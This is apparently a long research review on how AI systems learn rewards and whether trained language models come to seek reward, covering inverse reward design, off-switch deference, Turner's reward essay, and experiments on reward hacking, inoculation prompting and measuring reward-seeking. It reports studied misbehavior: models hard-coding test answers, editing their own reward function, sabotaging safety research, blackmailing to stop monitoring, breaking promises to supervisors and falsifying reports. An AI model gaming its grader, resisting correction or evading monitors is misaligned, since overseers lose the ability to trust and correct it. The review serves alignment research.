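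An agent can manipulate how its reward is learned even when it cannot rig the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess and rewards it for winning with that color. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opponent's reward. The chance of a reward for White's victory is still 50%, so the process is not riggable, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, that the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. They call such a process *uninfluenceable*.

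One way to keep an agent from manipulating its reward is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose a person will write a reward in an envelope in an hour. An agent that maximizes whatever is written there can write the reward itself. If it instead maximizes the reward the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing in the envelope has no effect on its goal. The agent then has to predict what the person would have written, and it may ignore a real correction that the person would not have made if the agent had stayed off.

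Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may still want to be able to modify it, because they can't work out everything in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change that process. The agent then has no reason to prevent people from replacing the process if it goes wrong.

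### The model of the designer

All the methods that infer goals from human choices need a model of how people make those choices. The designer has to supply this model to a direct learner. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a learner can't acquire it from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward and so can't check which choices go with which intentions.

Repeated evidence can make an error in the model worse. Suppose Alice writes rewards for ten similar maps, and all ten send the robot along the dirt. If her choices are independent, each one favors "she dislikes grass" by about 3.5 to 1, and together they favor it by about 300,000 to 1. But if she copied the first reward nine times, the copies add no evidence, and the probability that she dislikes grass should still be 78%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes independent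 errors and propose studying designers with systematic biases.

A defender can reply that taking the reward literally also assumes a model of the designer, one in which she never makes mistakes, and that this model is certainly wrong. This is a good argument for some uncertainty, but it doesn't show that any particular model is accurate enough to rely on. Better models can come from data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and found that models combining imitation of these people with planning produced the best assistants. In the navigation tests of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot learned best when it modeled the human as acting fairly well but imperfectly.

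### What happens as uncertainty shrinks

Uncertainty about people's goals gives a system a reason to accept correction, but that reason weakens as the system learns those goals. Suppose a robot can carry out a plan or let a person decide whether it should. The plan is worth 10 if the robot has understood the person's goals and −10 if it hasn't. The person approves good plans and blocks bad ones, either every time or 95% of the time.

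| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the robot gains only 0.1 by asking a perfect judge and loses 0.4 by asking a fallible one. Acting at once is the right choice if that confidence is justified, but if it comes from a wrong model of the person, the robot will act without asking when it most needs correction.

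Giving the person more information doesn't always help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI always has a reason to defer, but in some intermediate cases it defers less when the person is better informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person sees, even when both have the same goal and the person acts optimally.

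The strongest reply is that uncertainty shrinks only where the evidence is relevant. Alice could test her robot on a thousand maps without lava, and it should remain exactly as unsure about lava as before. Marklund and colleagues add a general limit in their paper on catastrophe. If a designer's message has k bits, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where I(r*; r̂) is the information that the resulting reward r̂ carries about the true reward r*. Treating the reward as evidence can't get around this limit, but it can keep the system from acting as though the missing information were there. An agent that maximizes its average estimate loses this benefit once it can learn nothing more. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that when the robot in their game acts alone after the teaching ends, its optimal policy is to treat the average θ as if it were the true one. Inverse reward design avoids lava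 only because it replaces the average with the worst case.

### Language models

Very little of this has been applied to language models, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use inverse reward design to train one. Some recent papers cite the idea but do something different. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that every reward model is imperfect and adjusts how strongly a system selects high-scoring responses, which limits the damage from errors without inferring what the designers meant. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) offers a Bayesian framework that an outside auditor, rather than the model itself, would use to verify a language model's objectives.

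Inverse reward design needs an agent that receives a reward function and then decides how to plan with it. This is a likely obstacle in RLHF, where the policy normally never receives the reward function and so cannot interpret it. A developer could make the inference instead and train the policy on a more cautious reward. Some developers lower the score where several reward models disagree, which resembles the last step of inverse reward design. But this leaves out the first two steps, so it can miss a mistake that all the reward models share because of how developers collected the comparisons.

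Laidlaw and colleagues outline how their approach might replace RLHF, but leave this for future work. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would read the task description and judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. Uncertainty about the task would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. But training would still treat the judge's verdict as the true reward, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

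## Does a trained model pursue its reward?

A language model normally doesn't receive its reward function during training, yet researchers often describe the trained model as trying to maximize its reward. If they are right, every error in the reward function becomes an error in the model's goal, including errors about situations that never came up in training. If they are wrong, the reward matters only through the changes it made to the model during training.

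### Which goals a reward can express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a number an agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what must be true of a goal for this to hold.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

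| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equal | Having no view at all on whether a just outcome beats a merciful one |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate, and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one leaves their order unchanged | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for banana or chocolate to one for apple or chocolate |
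| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing every risk of death, however small, for any ordinary gain |

A goal that meets these four conditions has a utility function u over whole histories. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the goal has to meet a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. For any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

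u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A first step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Suppose a single shoe is worth nothing to someone, an apple is worth 1, and a pair of shoes is worth 10. She prefers an apple to a right shoe until she has a left shoe, when her preference reverses, so no reward for single steps can express this goal. The problem disappears if each observation includes what she already owns, because getting a right shoe when she has a left one is then a different step from getting it when she doesn't.

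The reward hypothesis is therefore true of many goals but not all. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent receives the reward. In both cases, the theorem concerns only which goals a reward can express. A designer could write a reward that expresses the goal perfectly and still train a policy on it that pursues something else.

### What reward does to a network

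The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this gap the center of an influential essay. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, considers policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. After the policy gives output y in situation x, the simplest algorithm of this kind changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · A(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

Here α is the step size and A(y) is the advantage, which is the reward minus its average. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises this output's probability fastest. The reward enters only as a multiplier that determines whether the output becomes more or less likely, and by how much. The network's existing parameters determine what changes inside it. The formula doesn't give the network a description of the reward or a desire for more of it.

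For example, suppose a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, and the robot does so with probability

sigmoid(w₁ · trash + w₂ · watched).

The first input is 1 when trash is in view, the second is 1 when the person is watching, and each is 0 otherwise. In training both are always 1, because the person has to watch to press the reward button. Every update therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value.

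| | Weights before training | Weights after training | Bins trash when watched | Bins trash when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that starts out responding to trash | 2, −2 | 4, 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Robot that starts out responding to the watcher | −2, 2 | 0, 4 | 98% | 50% |

Both robots are trained with the same reward rule and behave identically throughout training, binning trash half the time at first and 98% of the time at the end. An inspector who saw only the rewards and training behavior could not tell which robot will do its job when the person leaves.

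Turner concludes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent," strengthening whatever computations led to it, and doesn't express how good an outcome is. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, such as a robot that presses its own button and leaves the trash on the floor. Turner doesn't expect training to produce one by default. If the robot has earned reward only while dealing with trash, training has strengthened its computations about trash but never a plan to press the button. A robot that understood the button might even avoid it, because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

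Turner argues that this is compatible with the textbook theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, because those theorems assume thorough exploration. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, the brain's reward system would force everyone to seek out the most rewarding drug, even if it were on the other side of the world.

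The practical advice is to ask what a given reward would strengthen in the network being trained, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize. This is a pure form of the incentive view, because it doesn't treat the reward as a description of what anyone wants.

### Does training select for reward-seeking anyway?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment under Turner's essay that training does select for policies with high reward. A capable policy that chooses whatever it expects will earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should favor the first. Lukas Finnveden added that earning reward and completing the task nearly always differ a little when people give the reward. Suppose raters approve of only 90% of correct answers, because some correct answers surprise them. A policy that aims at correctness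 would earn an average reward of 0.9, while one that aims at approval could earn close to 1.

Turner had anticipated part of this objection. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favors agents that seek the goal, or red things, as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim.

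This is a good answer when the reward matches the task throughout training, as it did for the two robots. It is weaker in Finnveden's case, where only the policy that aims at approval fits all the rewards. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn its goals, replied that other pressures in training could outweigh a small difference in reward. The size of that difference is therefore crucial, and the research on over-optimization suggests that it is often large for learned reward models.

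*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) states the opposing view more flatly. On this view, developers may combine an automatic check, a reward model and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but the policy maximizes their combined output, including any remaining errors. This is hard to dispute as a description of the pressure during training, but it doesn't determine what the trained model will do when all three are gone, which is where the two robots differed.

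Agents that plan are a harder case for Turner. Jacob Cannell argued in the same discussion that an agent able to predict its future reward will seek the highest predicted reward, even in situations it has never encountered. Byrnes qualifies this in *Reward Function Design*. A planning agent usually evaluates plans with a learned value function, which approximates the reward in familiar situations but may be wrong about new ones. Many people avoid addictive drugs that would be highly rewarding, because their learned values lead them to reject the idea before they experience any reward. Some alcoholics even take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, changing their own reward to match their values.

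Byrnes considers it dangerous either to close this gap between value and reward or to leave it open. If training continues until the agent's motivations fit the reward very closely, they will also fit any errors in the reward. If the designer stops training early, the agent keeps whatever motivations it happens to have at that point. An agent might also carry out a plan to tamper with its reward before any correction could reach it.

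Pretraining gives a third reason for doubt. Unlike the robot, which started with no idea of reward, a language model has read about rewards, graders and cheating AI systems before reinforcement learning begins. So from the start of that training, it can consider what a grader is likely to want, and if doing so leads to higher scores, the updates will make such reasoning more common. Turner noted in 2022 that pretrained language models might be different and that the essay hadn't analyzed them.

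### Gaming a task and pursuing the signal

In 2025, Turner conceded this last point. The original argument was that an agent develops other values before it has any concept of reward, and Turner no longer endorses it for language models. Turner also came to think that models might imitate the AIs that seek reward described in their training data, and that a developer who wanted a model to prioritize reward could probably just instruct it to.

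Turner still held that reward is not by definition the goal of a trained system, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not by itself produce systems that mainly pursue reward. Many readers thought that cheating by language models had already refuted the last claim. Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its program. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Language models often game specifications. In an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step toward editing its own reward function, it did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

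The distinction is useful for cases like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, which gamed its specification without any concept of a reward. But the distinction leaves out an intermediate case, in which a model works out what its grader will accept and produces exactly that without interfering with the reward signal. Such a model would not count against Turner's 2025 forecast, which would fail only if a system tried to influence the signal itself and chose reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices. A developer would still have much the same reasons to worry about this model, since its good behavior would depend on what it expects the grader to check.

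### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

If a reward strengthens the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself, training on entirely correct answers could still teach bad habits. Turner had suggested this idea, and Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, so they counted any program that passed them all as a hack.

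The researchers first generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then threw out every hack, checked the remaining 146 solutions by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them. They kept the encouraging prompt in one version of the training data and removed it in the other, so that the model learned to give the same solutions without the encouragement.

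On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt left in hacked less than before, while the model trained with the prompt removed hacked more, nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way only on hacks. The solutions in both training sets were equally honest, but half of the reasoning texts that preceded them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case before settling on the honest program.

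The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

The labels were perfect only for the final programs, but the fine-tuning also taught the model to reproduce the unlabeled reasoning word for word. Several commenters therefore asked for a version trained on the programs alone, to show whether the reasoning was responsible. One commenter also considered it almost certain that training makes a written line of reasoning more common. The commenter was less certain of Turner's older claim that training strengthens the hidden computations that actually produced an answer, because the update makes the same words more likely in whatever way is easiest.

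The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, on one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. Azarbal and colleagues say the effect they found is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, the result counts against judging a reward only by whether it scores each final answer correctly.

### The same behavior under a different prompt

Developers can also limit the damage from a bad reward by changing the training prompt. Two groups independently proposed *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to do what the developer doesn't want it to learn. The developer then leaves the instruction out when the model is deployed.

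The simplest demonstration is in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025). Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. The model learned both habits after ordinary training. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," it later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

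In *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test, the resulting model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same programs without the instruction.

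Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. The update formula shows how this could work. Suppose a model's probability of cheating is the sigmoid of the sum of two weights, one that applies to all coding tasks and one that applies only when the instruction is present. The first weight starts at −4, and training continues until the model cheats 98% of the time, which requires a total weight of 4.

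| Training prompt | Cheating before training, with this prompt | Both weights after training | Cheating later, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2% | 4, unused | 98% |
| Instruction that has no effect at first | 2% | 0, 4 | 50% |
| Instruction that the model already follows | 88% | −3, 7 | 5% |

An instruction that already produces the behavior leaves little for training to add. This matches Wichers and colleagues' rule of thumb that the more strongly an instruction elicits the bad behavior before training, the better it usually inoculates against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the untrained model responded to the instructions at all. The middle row is too optimistic, because instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse in their experiments. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is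 correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning. The most important result for reward design comes from reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

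Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They trained models with either an ordinary prompt or one that called cheating acceptable, and scored programs the same way in both cases. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end. Those trained with the ordinary prompt became more willing to take actions such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. Those told that cheating was acceptable scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from changing the prompt this way, so the effect may depend on the model or the setup.

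So the effect of the rewarded behavior depended on whether the model was breaking a rule or following one, which no one could have learned by studying the reward function alone.

Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The model in the last row of the table shows a simple form of this failure, since it still cheats 98% of the time if the instruction returns. In the paper, the effect was smaller, but still present, when the training data came from the model itself or included reasoning. Reinforcement learning data usually come from the model itself and often include reasoning.

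### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

None of these experiments shows whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Observing the model in ordinary training can't settle this, because a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is to satisfy the grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Reading the model's reasoning helps only a little. A model that writes about getting a high reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, and one that never mentions the grader may still be acting on what it expects the grader to reward.

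In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs and measured the effect on their behavior. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

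The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then solve the same programming problems, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. The measure is

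gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

A gap of 100 percentage points would mean the model always follows the grader, and a gap of −100 would mean it always follows users. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model might ignore both or give them equal weight.

The documents must give graders and users opposing preferences. Otherwise, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early trials, documents about a single authority changed behavior by roughly the same amount whichever authority they described. The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

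They first applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested conflicts over three matters of coding style between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of these three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap between two of the other authorities changed comparatively little when the documents put them in conflict. The growth in the grader's favor was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, including one set of realistic programming exercises.

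A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also test cases where honesty conflicts with finishing the task. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
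|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have seen only an improvement in honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

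### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues explain that the original model already favored the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. It had still moved toward users compared with the original model, so changes in the gap are easier to trust than its absolute size.

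Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader's preference on list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned how the models cheated, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the models' coding style followed the grader's preference.

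Højmark and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend over training comes from a single run of one model family. The documents about one authority may have been more convincing than those about another, and fine-tuning on them may have changed the models in unintended ways. The fine-tuning recipe needed a lot of adjustment, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the recipe had failed.

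Another reason to be careful with invented documents is that a model trained on them can apparently profess a belief that doesn't shape what it learns later. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model endorsed this idea in interviews and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Stating the same idea in the training prompt, by contrast, had prevented the problem.

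This weakens the contrastive method less than it might seem. Højmark and colleagues measure what a model does immediately after reading the documents, and a belief that did not affect behavior would make the gap smaller. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, which could produce a false trend, but then the gaps between users, leadership and the European law should also have grown.

Other evidence suggests more directly that models represent graders. One late o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number but also received stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it gave an even number to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows only that such behavior occurs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

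Turner could accept all of this and still maintain the narrower claim. A model that uses the quotation marks its grader prefers hasn't tried to seize the reward signal, and it may want approval only as a means to something else. But the results make it hard to treat the grader as merely an outside cause of changes in the network, because some models in some settings also reason about the grader and act on that reasoning.

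### What this means for someone designing a reward

If a model doesn't represent its grader, an error in the reward affects training only when the policy happens to produce an output that the error mis-scores, and a rare enough error may never come up. The designer can then focus on scoring the policy's own outputs well, and should treat the prompt and the starting model as part of the incentive, since they affect what a reward reinforces.

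A model that represents its grader can find the same flaw by reasoning. If it knows that the grader only runs the visible tests, it can infer that it can ignore everything else, without first happening to sample a solution that does so. The comparison with an employee who studies the bonus scheme fits such a model much better than a policy that learns only by trial and error. The reward then has to be accurate for anything the model might think of, as the estimate view requires, and this is far harder to achieve.

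Even a perfectly accurate grader would not remove reward-seeking once a model has it. If the grader always rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal get the same score, so training doesn't favor either. More varied training tasks don't help as long as the reward-seeker predicts the grader correctly. But an accurate grader does remove the advantage a reward-seeker gets from grading errors. If the grader is wrong in 5% of cases and a model can recognize them, seeking reward scores up to five percentage points higher than doing the task.

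Byrnes argues that the problem comes from rewards that depend only on visible behavior, because a penalty for lying is then the same as a penalty for getting caught. A reward could also depend on what happens inside the model, as Byrnes thinks human social instincts depend on what happens inside the brain. Adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward is a crude version of this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* warns that the policy may then learn reasoning that the monitor fails to catch.

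An easier option is to make the instructions match the reward. When a developer knows that some tests are exploitable but can't fix them, they can say so in the training prompt, so that the model doesn't have to choose between the user's apparent wishes and its score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels each prompt with the kind of evaluation that applies, so that the model can learn how its behavior should differ between weak and strong oversight. So far, only two small experiments support this method. Azarbal and colleagues have also reversed their own experiment, generating responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then reinforcing them under a prompt that tolerates it.

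Højmark and colleagues propose measuring the gap repeatedly during training. If it suddenly widens in the grader's favor, the grader might have begun to reward something the model recognizes as unintended, even if the developer hasn't noticed. No one has yet tested whether the measurement can detect such a flaw early enough to be useful.
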